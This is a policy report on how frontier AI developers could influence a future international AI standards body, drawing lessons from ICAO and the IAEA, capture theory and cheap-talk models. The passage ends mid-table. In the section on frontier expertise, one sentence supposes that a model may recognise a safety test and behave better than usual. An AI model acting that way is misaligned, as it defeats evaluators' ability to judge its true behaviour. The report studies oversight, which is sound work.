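# How frontier AI developers could influence an international AI standards body: lessons from nuclear and aviation

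## How ICAO and the IAEA set standards, and the proposals for an AI counterpart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are intergovernmental organisations that write safety standards for aviation and nuclear power. Companies have no vote in either, but airlines, aircraft makers, reactor designers and plant operators still influence the standards, for instance through a seat at meetings, an employee on loan to the secretariat, or a government that treats the company's interest as its own. In this report, a channel is a regular route by which a company's interests or information reach the people who write or apply a standard.

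Since 2023, academics, politicians and AI companies have proposed ICAO and the IAEA as models for an AI standards body. This would be an organisation of states that sets safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable systems yet built. No such body exists with the major AI powers as members. If states create one, the companies that train these systems (the frontier developers) will want a say in its rules. Their influence will depend partly on who writes the first draft, who may comment on it, who decides, and what states must do after the decision. ICAO and the IAEA handle these matters differently.

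### ICAO: from expert panel to filed difference

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944, setting up ICAO, which is based in Montreal. By its own count, ICAO has 193 member states and manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, spread across 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention and six books of procedures. These cover pilots' licences, airworthiness, airports, air traffic control, accident investigation and the environment. ICAO addresses its standards to states, and national authorities license pilots, certify aircraft and ground airlines under national law.

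*Making SARPs*, by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes how ICAO develops its standards and recommended practices (SARPs) from the viewpoint of an outside participant. The process begins with a proposal to solve a problem, which can come from a state, ICAO's secretariat or an international organisation such as IFATCA. An outsider can therefore take part from the start, by defining the problem. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, then approves a "job card" with the problem, the planned steps and a timetable. It normally gives complex subjects to a panel of technical experts nominated by states and by international organisations, including IFATCA. The panel works in meetings and by correspondence until it reaches consensus.

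The draft then returns to the Commission. States nominate its 19 members and the ICAO Council appoints them, but, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, they act independently and do not represent the interest of any state or region. Observers from states and industry also take part. The Commission's preliminary review normally covers only controversial issues that need attention before the text goes out, so a clause on which the panel agreed may get no close reading until governments receive it. ICAO sends the draft to states and international organisations in a "State letter", with three months to reply. International associations can answer in their own name, which gives outsiders another chance to influence the draft, this time formally. The secretariat analyses the comments, and the Commission settles the final text.

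ICAO's 36-state Council decides whether to adopt an amendment to the standards, and the Chicago Convention requires a two-thirds vote. After adoption, only governments have a say. They have three months to register disapproval, and a majority of member states must do so to stop the amendment. Otherwise, it takes effect four months after adoption and normally becomes applicable four months after that. One month before the applicability date, states must notify ICAO of any differences between the new standard and their own rules.

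Amendment 44 to Annex 15, which covers the aeronautical information that states publish for pilots and airlines, followed this calendar. It came from the fifth meeting of ICAO's Meteorology Panel, and the Council adopted it on 2 April 2025. It took effect on 4 August and became applicable on 27 November. ICAO's *State letter AN 2/2.9-25/27* included a form for governments to disapprove all or part of the amendment, another for them to report compliance or differences, and an impact assessment. ICAO gives far more notice of some other changes. Its *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) includes certification rules for heliports that apply a year later than the rest of their amendment, and one group of provisions that does not apply until November 2030.

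ICAO usually says a standard takes about two years from initial proposal to adoption. IFATCA also gives two years, but at one point counts them from the Commission's preliminary review to the date of application, which excludes the panel's work. If that count is right, a contested technical standard could take much longer than two years in total.

ICAO standards bind states, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention allows a state to depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO. Recommended practices carry less weight, and ICAO only invites states to report that they do not follow them. Governments take the duty to notify seriously. The Council of the EU treats ICAO's decisions on the annexes as having legal effect, so it agrees a common EU position before the ICAO Council decides. In March 2026 the European Union (2026) settled its position on Amendment 20 to Annex 13, which covers accident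 investigation. It would register no disapproval and would notify compliance, and if EU law later diverged from the standard, the Commission would prepare a notice of difference. Some states also publish their departures. Airservices Australia, the country's air navigation provider, lists Australia's by annex in *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026).

ICAO audits how well each state oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results. It cannot fine anyone, and the pressure to comply comes mostly from other states. Under the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot's licences unless the issuing state's requirements fall below ICAO's minimum standards. A state that falls short risks having its airlines shut out of foreign airports. Airlines and manufacturers therefore have a strong commercial reason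 to care what the standards contain, even though the standards are addressed to states rather than companies.

### The IAEA: from document proposal to endorsement

The Vienna-based IAEA was established when its Statute came into force in 1957, and has about 180 member states. It has two different jobs, safeguards and safety, which people often confuse when they talk of an "IAEA for AI". For safeguards, inspectors check, under binding agreements with states, that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. For safety, the Statute authorises the agency to establish standards that protect health, life and property from radiation, but inspectors do not visit states to enforce them.

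The IAEA's fundamental principles make regulating safety a national responsibility, which international cooperation is meant to support, according to the agency's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2023) for a guide on regulatory experience. The principles also make a concession to operators. Their fundamental safety objective, reprinted in the IAEA guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, is to protect people and the environment "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities". An operator who finds a draft standard too costly can therefore cite the agency's own objective in arguing against it.

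The IAEA's safety standards have three levels. A single Safety Fundamentals document sits at the top, followed by the Safety Requirements and then a larger number of Safety Guides, which recommend ways to meet the requirements. The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work of producing a standard into 14 steps, and the first four concern only whether to write it. An IAEA technical officer prepares a proposal, called a "document preparation profile" (DPP), with a justification and a scope. An internal committee reviews it, then one or more of the five Safety Standards Committees, then the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees all five. These four steps take at least seven months in total, and drafting begins only after them.

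Drafting, step 5, is the step most open to outsiders. The technical officer proposes external experts to help write the text, including people suggested by committee members, and IAEA directors approve them. The experts meet in one or more "consultancy meetings" over two to twelve months (two months is the minimum for an addendum). This step does not limit the choice of experts to civil servants, so an engineer from a reactor company could help write the first version of a guide that national regulators will later apply to the company's reactors.

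The Safety Standards Committees review the text twice, once before member states see it and once after. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, states nominate senior representatives as members and an IAEA deputy director general appoints them. Unlike ICAO's commissioners, members present a national view, and the agency expects them to consult "national stakeholders" first. A company can therefore put its views to the committee through its government's representative. It can also attend, because members may bring experts to support them and the agency can invite non-governmental bodies as observers case by case, usually at their own expense.

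All member states may comment at step 8, between the two reviews. Only governments are formally consulted at this stage, whereas ICAO also sends its State letter to international organisations. A company that wants a change to the text at this point therefore has to persuade a government to request it. Industry still watches this stage closely. In *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry association, alerted its members to two drafts open for comment in spring 2025, including a new version of the licensing guide, and gave the deadline for each.

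After the agency has dealt with the comments and the committees have approved the text again, the Commission on Safety Standards endorses it. Final approval comes from the IAEA's Director General or its Board of Governors (*IAEA Safety Standards overview*, 2025). The Board, made up of 35 states, approves Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General can issue a Safety Guide. The IAEA says the process takes several years.

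The IAEA's guide DS537, on how to demonstrate the safety of reactors that use innovative technology, gives a sense of what "several years" means. The agency is writing it because states have become more interested in small modular reactors and other advanced designs. The fourth version of the proposal, IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), is dated 6 October 2022. By August 2024 the agency had a full draft, *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), ready for the committees' first review. According to IAEA's *Explanatory Note*, the text went through consultants' meetings, three Safety Standards Committees and the separate committee for nuclear security before member states were asked to comment. IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States* set the deadline for comments at 1 August 2025, nearly three years after the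 fourth version of the proposal. In September 2025 GRS's *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Reactor Designs*, a tracking page kept by Germany's expert organisation for reactor safety, still listed the guide at step 8 of 14.

DS537 is probably the closest document in either agency to what an AI standards body would have to write. It covers reactor designs that differ from existing plants, and the designers know most about them because regulators have little experience of operating them. But reactors take years to license and build, while a developer can release several generations of AI models in the time DS537 took to reach government comments. An AI body that copied these 14 steps would therefore be under pressure to take technical text from whoever had already written some.

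IAEA safety standards have less legal force than ICAO's. The IAEA's Statute makes them binding on the agency's own operations, and on states for projects that the agency assists. Otherwise, states can adopt, adapt or ignore them without filing a notice of difference. Many national regulators do base their rules on them, so an IAEA recommendation can become a condition of a plant's licence. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to maintain a regulator and submit reports for peer review, but it does not make the IAEA's standards legally binding.

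### The proposals for AI

Two academic papers from 2023 developed the analogy in some detail. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlined four possible bodies. One of them, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", resembles ICAO and the IAEA. It would set international standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. The other three would, respectively, build scientific consensus, spread access to the technology and pool safety research. Some contributors worked for frontier developers at the time, including Ho and Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind and Miles Brundage at OpenAI.

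*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, borrows more directly from aviation. It proposes an "International AI Organization" that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave each state to regulate its own companies, much as ICAO audits a state's oversight of its airlines but leaves the state to regulate them. To enforce the standards, participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and would not sell such a jurisdiction the specialised chips that AI needs. As with airlines that can be shut out of foreign airports, a developer's access to foreign markets would depend on the content of the standard and on its own government's certification.

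Governments took up the idea publicly in September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The version the President of Finland published on 21 September had signatures from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The Dutch government released the call the next day, by which time 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

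"Explore" is a cautious verb. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) described the statement as a call for binding safety measures, which slightly overstates it. The signatories do want "mandatory" testing before a model's release, but they address that demand to companies, in a sentence about the companies' own safety protocols, and don't say who would make the testing mandatory. Stanciuc listed the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, among the states that had not signed, along with the UK, France, Japan and India. Their absence weakens the statement further, although it remained open to others. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming G20 presidency.

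On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries, including the UK, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) together with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and to independent third-party evaluation overseen by national authorities. They also agreed to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. However, they created no new institution and left open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with the reporting. The developers were parties to the text from the start, whereas neither ICAO nor the IAEA lets companies sign decisions alongside heads of government.

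In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at the APEC summit that autumn. Its stated purposes are to promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries and eventually create a widely agreed global framework of rules and standards. The purposes Li announced did not include checking whether states or companies comply, and in that respect the plan is further from the IAEA's safeguards than the September call is.

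UN members disagree about AI governance well before any question of inspectors arises. In late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft makes a modest claim, affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text tried to influence a separate UN digital process before talks there had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Norway and Japan also voted against. Several of these governments had asked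 for an international institution only two months earlier, so the vote is poor evidence that they oppose one. It does show that agreeing on where to negotiate may be hard.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI that week, a month before leaving office. He was speaking on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Reports differ on what he asked states to do. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline. According to the UN's own news service, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked them to begin discussions on one.

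A day later, Guterres called before the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also named aviation and nuclear energy among the technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account. He pointed to two existing UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, for reaching agreement on the baselines, methods and oversight.

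Three functions recur across the proposals: setting standards, verifying compliance and convening states. The September call includes all three. Convening is the least contentious, and the Russian draft contains little else. Most of the other plans, including China's, call for common standards of some kind. The proposals differ on verification. Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify states, the Paris signatories would rely on third-party evaluators under national authorities, and the September signatories ask only for an institution that can "enable" verification. An "IAEA for AI" that both wrote safety standards and sent inspectors to check compliance would combine two jobs that the IAEA keeps separate.

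The governments have so far said much less about procedure. None has proposed who would sit on the drafting panel of an AI standards body, or said whether the panel could include a developer's engineers.

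## What industry influence is and how to compare its channels

An engineer from a frontier developer who joined a drafting panel could correct a safety test that does not work, or talk the panel out of one that works well but costs the company too much. Both would be influence, because the standard would have been different without the company. Lobbying, a narrower term, is communication with officials that a company undertakes or pays for to affect a decision, and it often fails. A company can have influence without lobbying, for instance if a committee short of time copies a test procedure that the company published for its own use.

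### Capture and information capture

Capture occurs when rules meant to serve the public consistently serve a narrow interest group at the public's expense. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His classic examples were truck weight limits and occupational licences, which can protect established businesses from competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

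Some definitions of capture are so broad that they cover all influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Under this definition, even an engineer who corrects a panel's faulty test would count as capturing the panel.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require much more. They define capture as industry repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, through "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore set out an account of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, that the industry intended this shift, and that it plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The OECD defines "policy capture"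 similarly, but covers public decisions of any kind and any narrow group or person who benefits.

The US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft, shows how these definitions differ. The aviation industry had urged Congress to pass it because industry leaders believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. The Act counts as capture under the broad definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's, because it moved policy toward the public interest on any plausible account of what that is.

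The opposite case in the same industry is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could enter the market and which the United States later abolished. Carpenter and Moss think it comes closer than any other American case to meeting their full standard, but they still consider the proof of the airlines' own role "elusive".

Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new regime. Under weak capture, industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. Capture that makes rules too lenient, which they call "corrosive" capture, is probably the bigger risk for an AI standards body. A developer would only need the standards to be weaker than the states intended, not to put its competitors at a disadvantage.

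Companies can gain control over a regulator's decisions, without anyone lying, through the volume and complexity of the technical information they send. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter the material, which leaves participants with an incentive to send too much rather than too little. An agency with a small staff then can't read it all, and neither can the groups that might have objected.

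Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in US AI policy. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

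That finding is weaker evidence against Wagner than it seems. The comparison holds the length of comments constant, but a company would overwhelm an agency partly by writing long comments. Citations are also a poor measure of technical information, since a company can describe its own test results without citing anything. And companies can supplement public comments with private meetings.

### Inferring influence from outcomes

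Stigler thought analysts should deduce a regulation's true purpose from who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss reject this, quoting the economist Roger Noll's objection that the method is close to circular, because any regulation redistributes income and anyone who looks for winners will find some.

US limits on cotton dust in the workplace show how hard it is to tell why firms support a rule. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied with the limits. He presumed that they now valued the limits because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could have survived because of inertia, American institutions that make any change difficult, or public support. A frontier developer that backs expensive mandatory testing invites the same suspicion as the textile firms, but its support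 alone doesn't prove that it wants to keep competitors out.

Engstrom (2013) points out that a claim of capture depends on what the rule would have been without the industry's efforts. A regulator's references to industry don't reveal this. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject to build a record that will stand up in court.

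Influence can also leave no trace. If a developer persuades a drafting panel not to write a clause, governments that later receive the draft will have nothing to object to.

Judging whether a company has captured a regulator requires an account of the public interest, which is itself difficult to establish. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An AI standards body would have a founding agreement instead. A developer that influenced the wording of that agreement would change the criterion for judging whether the developer had later captured the body.

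### What policy experts have seen AI companies do

Since outcomes are weak evidence, another approach is to ask people who watch policy being made. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews, mostly with people from US government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

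| Mechanism | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and collaborations that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical expertise or to prominent executives | 7 |
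| Media capture | Influence on policy through the press | 7 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the process | 1 |

Wei and colleagues group agenda-setting, information management and information overload under the heading "information capture". Only overload is capture in Wagner's sense, and just one interviewee raised it, while nine raised information management. Companies seem to have given officials working on AI too few facts more often than too many. Only one interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, and that interviewee suspected companies of slowing down the bodies that write AI standards.

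The numbers show how many interviewees thought a mechanism was important, but don't measure its effect. Wei and colleagues found their interviewees partly through referrals and didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when no rules for such systems were in force in the United States, the UK or the EU. They also concern national politics, where companies can offer campaign donations or jobs in a legislator's district, whereas the staff of an international secretariat don't run for election.

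Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on AI. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, and two of those doubted it. One argued that AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

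The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up nearly as often. This suggests that even people who mostly share a profession would find it hard to agree on an account of the public interest in AI, which is the first thing Carpenter and Moss require.

A later, broader study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news articles around large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but much weaker evidence that their influence changed a rule, which a claim of capture requires.

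### What industry input is good for

Regulators often need knowledge that companies have. Someone who has never trained a frontier model could easily write a test that developers can pass without making anything safer, or one that no developer can run. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators expertise and insight into what is happening inside companies.

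Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, objects to the word "capture." A close relationship between a regulator and an industry can give the regulator information nobody else has, and companies may comply more readily with rules they helped make workable. On this view, the question is when closeness serves the public. *Regulatory capture and quality* argues that industry influence can capture a regulator and still improve the rule, because of the information that comes with it.

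In 2006, the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy to allies. They argued that lobbyists mostly give information and staff work to legislators who already agree with them, so that those legislators can do more, and leave opponents alone. In a standards body, a developer might write technical papers for a national delegation that already shares its view. That delegation could then put forward more text than the others without any delegate changing position, so anyone looking only for changed positions would miss the developer's influence.

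### What an interested expert can credibly say

How much a standards body can learn from a company depends on how far their interests differ. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not, and the expert can say anything without penalty.

Suppose an AI standards body must choose how lenient a standard should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level is x. Every value of x is equally likely, and only the developer knows which is true. If the body chooses y, its loss is (y − x)². The developer's loss is (y − x − b)², so the developer wants the standard to be more lenient than the right level by b, its bias. The body knows b but can't check x.

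If the body believed the developer's reports, the developer would report x + b. The body would expect this and subtract b, so the developer would add more. The body therefore ignores precise reports, but the developer can still credibly say which of a few intervals x falls in. The body then chooses the middle of that interval.

Each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, b. Suppose a lower interval of length L meets an upper one of length M at the point a. The body chooses a − L/2 for the lower interval and a + M/2 for the upper one. When x is exactly a, the developer must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would misreport values close to a. Its ideal level, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the body's two choices, which gives M = L + 4b.

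With N intervals, the lengths sum to N times the shortest length plus 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum must equal 1. The shortest length must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) and *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) work through versions of this case.

A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, since the result must be below 1 and N = 3 gives 0.6 while N = 4 gives 1.2. The three messages cover the intervals from 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. The body's expected loss is then about 0.016 by Jiang's formula, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing, so even this crude advice removes about four-fifths of the loss. At a bias of 0.25, N = 2 gives exactly 1, so only one message is possible. The developer would send it whatever the truth was, so the body learns nothing.

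The intervals are narrowest at the strict end of the scale, so a developer that concedes the need for a strict standard gives the body more precise information than one that recommends a lenient standard. The developer's bias also hurts the developer itself. Its expected loss is the body's loss plus b², so on average it would do better if the body could believe it. A company therefore has a reason to welcome an outside check, at least before it knows what the check will find.

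The model leaves out that real companies can lose their reputation or face lawsuits if they lie, and that they can hand over evidence. Models of selective disclosure, where companies can withhold facts but not forge them, suit cases with evidence better. The model also assumes that the standards body knows a company's bias, which a real body would have to guess. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof of the basic theorem, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

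*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn, in public. If both are biased in the same direction, the second expert never helps. When the first exaggerates a little, the second has no reason to object because it also favors the exaggeration. In the paper's example, where the biases are 1/40 and 1/9, consulting only the less biased expert leaves the decision-maker with an expected loss of 0.0083. In the best outcome with three dividing points where both experts' messages matter, the loss is 0.0247, about three times as large.

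Hearing from two experts can help when their biases are opposed. An expert with a bias of 0.25 toward leniency conveys nothing alone. But if the body first hears from an expert who wants a stricter standard than it does, and then from the lenient one, it can learn the exact value of x whenever x is below 0.5. If the first expert understates x, the second objects, and the body chooses a level above x. The first expert would like that even less than the result of telling the truth, and so reports accurately. When x is above 0.5, the scale leaves no room for a high enough response. Two extremists, each with a bias of 0.5 or more, still convey nothing. According to the published abstract of *A model of expertise* (2001), a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

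Whether rival AI developers' biases point the same way depends on what the body asks them. Testing takes money and time for all of them, so their biases mostly point the same way on how strict a standard should be overall. A panel with engineers from five developers may then learn no more than a panel with engineers from only the least biased of the five.

Developers are more likely to disagree about who should bear the burden. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. A developer above the threshold has a reason to dispute a competitor's claim to be exempt, and the knowledge to do so. One former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors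 had to match them. Those competitors would have a reason to point out which practices do little for safety.

A standards body can learn from disagreements among developers only if they speak separately. When companies settle their differences in a trade association first, the body hears only one position. An interviewee with a background in technical research called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" on policy.

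Other groups would oppose the developers too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others whose livelihoods AI threatens to put pressure on any central regulator. It also notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. However, both experts in Krishna and Morgan's model know the truth, whereas a lawyers' association does not know how an unreleased AI system behaved in testing. To serve as the second expert, an opponent needs frontier expertise and access to the system. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, is a better candidate if developers give it that access.

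### Four questions for each channel

Researchers can rarely measure how much a company changed a standard, but they can compare the channels it might have used. Four questions cover most of what matters in that comparison.

1. Does the channel give access? A company needs a chance to put facts or text in front of the people who write the standard. Early access is usually worth more, because a first draft settles what everyone else will comment on.
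2. Can the body get the same thing elsewhere? If a university or a safety institute can supply the same expertise, a company gains little by threatening to withhold its own. If nobody else can, the body may have to accept the company's help on the company's terms.
3. Can the body check what the company tells it? A body that can run the test itself has no need to guess the company's bias. It needs staff and equipment for that, as well as a legal right to the data.
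4. Who pushes back? The most useful opponent has a contrary interest and enough knowledge to spot a misleading claim, and is present before the body decides. Another company counts only if its interest differs on the point at issue.

ICAO's State letter is a fairly weak channel, judged by these questions. Industry associations can comment only after the panel has written the text, and governments and other associations can argue against them. But ICAO can't check a cost claim that rests on a company's private figures.

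## How far frontier developers monopolise expertise

The case for expecting AI companies to dominate an international standards body assumes that the body can't get their expertise anywhere else. It runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier developers hold most of the expertise that anyone needs to judge frontier AI.
2. A standards body without experts of its own has to borrow them.
3. Borrowed experts bring the lender's interests with them.
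4. Developers will therefore influence an AI standards body more than airlines and reactor companies influence ICAO and the IAEA.

The conclusion compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, but the premises cover only AI. The conclusion follows only if the gap in expertise between governments and companies is smaller in nuclear power and aviation than in AI.

### What counts as frontier expertise

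Frontier expertise is the skill and practical experience needed to judge how companies build the most capable AI systems, test them and make them safe. It is different from data. A developer's report that its new model refused 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks is data, but it takes expertise to see that the test allowed too few attempts, or that the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. A standards body's experts can list what is missing from the report, but the body needs a legal right to the information to fill the gap. If it already has the data but can't interpret it, it needs to hire people who can.

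The developers' advantage has four parts: scientific knowledge, experience of training large models, access to models before release, and the computing power to run tests. The first two are expertise, and people need the last two to acquire it and keep it current.

Scientific knowledge is the most widely spread of the four. Universities and public institutes publish much of their research on how models learn and why tests fail. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, and China leads in the number of publications. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software.

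Experience of training large models is far more concentrated. People mostly learn what goes wrong in a large training run by working on one, and few organisations outside industry can pay for one. Companies produced 87 of the 95 "notable" models that Stanford HAI reported for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Many of the 95 are not at the frontier, because the research group Epoch AI, which compiled the list, picks models by hand for their performance, historical significance or citations. Outsiders can't learn much about training from documents either, because developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

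The importance of experience in training models depends on the standard. A panel that sets a pass mark for a finished model mostly needs people who understand tests, but one that writes rules for training, such as when a developer must stop and examine a half-trained model, needs people who have trained models.

Developers also decide who sees a model before its release. The UK institute and its US counterpart both have such access to leading models. The US body, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort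 and Guest, 2024) noted that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, so a developer could refuse them access. A law could quickly remove that option, but it could not give officials experience of training a model.

Access to computing power depends mainly on money. Models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low-budget test can miss a dangerous ability. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." The UK institute has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. By contrast, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has an unclear plan for obtaining computing power, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse,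 Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The paper adds that renting it from commercial cloud providers could create security risks when tests involve sensitive data.

### An oligopoly in two countries

"Near-monopoly" is a loose description of this market, since a monopoly has one seller. Five companies released 54 of the 95 notable models of 2025: OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. The United States had 50 and China 30, although a model with authors in both countries is counted twice. The Chinese companies are not far behind in quality. Quartz reports from the same index that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026.

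When several developers have the expertise a standards body needs, no single one can set the conditions for sharing it. If OpenAI declined to explain how it monitors a training run, the body could ask Google or Alibaba how they do it, and OpenAI would know this when deciding whether to refuse. Rivals would be less useful for judging whether a test was worth its cost, because the developers' interests coincide on that question.

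Most states have no frontier developer. Their delegates would have few domestic experts to consult and would have to rely on foreign companies or on the American and Chinese delegations, which have their own reasons to protect those companies. ICAO and the IAEA have members in the same position, but the knowledge those members lack is decades old and available from many more sources.

### Staff, pay and budgets

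Nobody has counted the people with frontier expertise, so the available measures are indirect. One is where new AI PhD graduates work. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that nearly 70% took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with about 21% in 2004. The trend may since have turned. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates (probably meaning the additional ones, not all of them) went to academia rather than industry, according to a summary of the AI Index, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026). However, a doctorate without access to a large training run provides only part of the expertise.

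Pay is a more direct obstacle for public bodies. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff, and the table shows their figures alongside staff numbers and funding. The US funding figure comes from an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| Organisation | Staff | Funding | Technical base pay | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | $126,000–175,000 | AI Security Institute; Gardhouse and colleagues |
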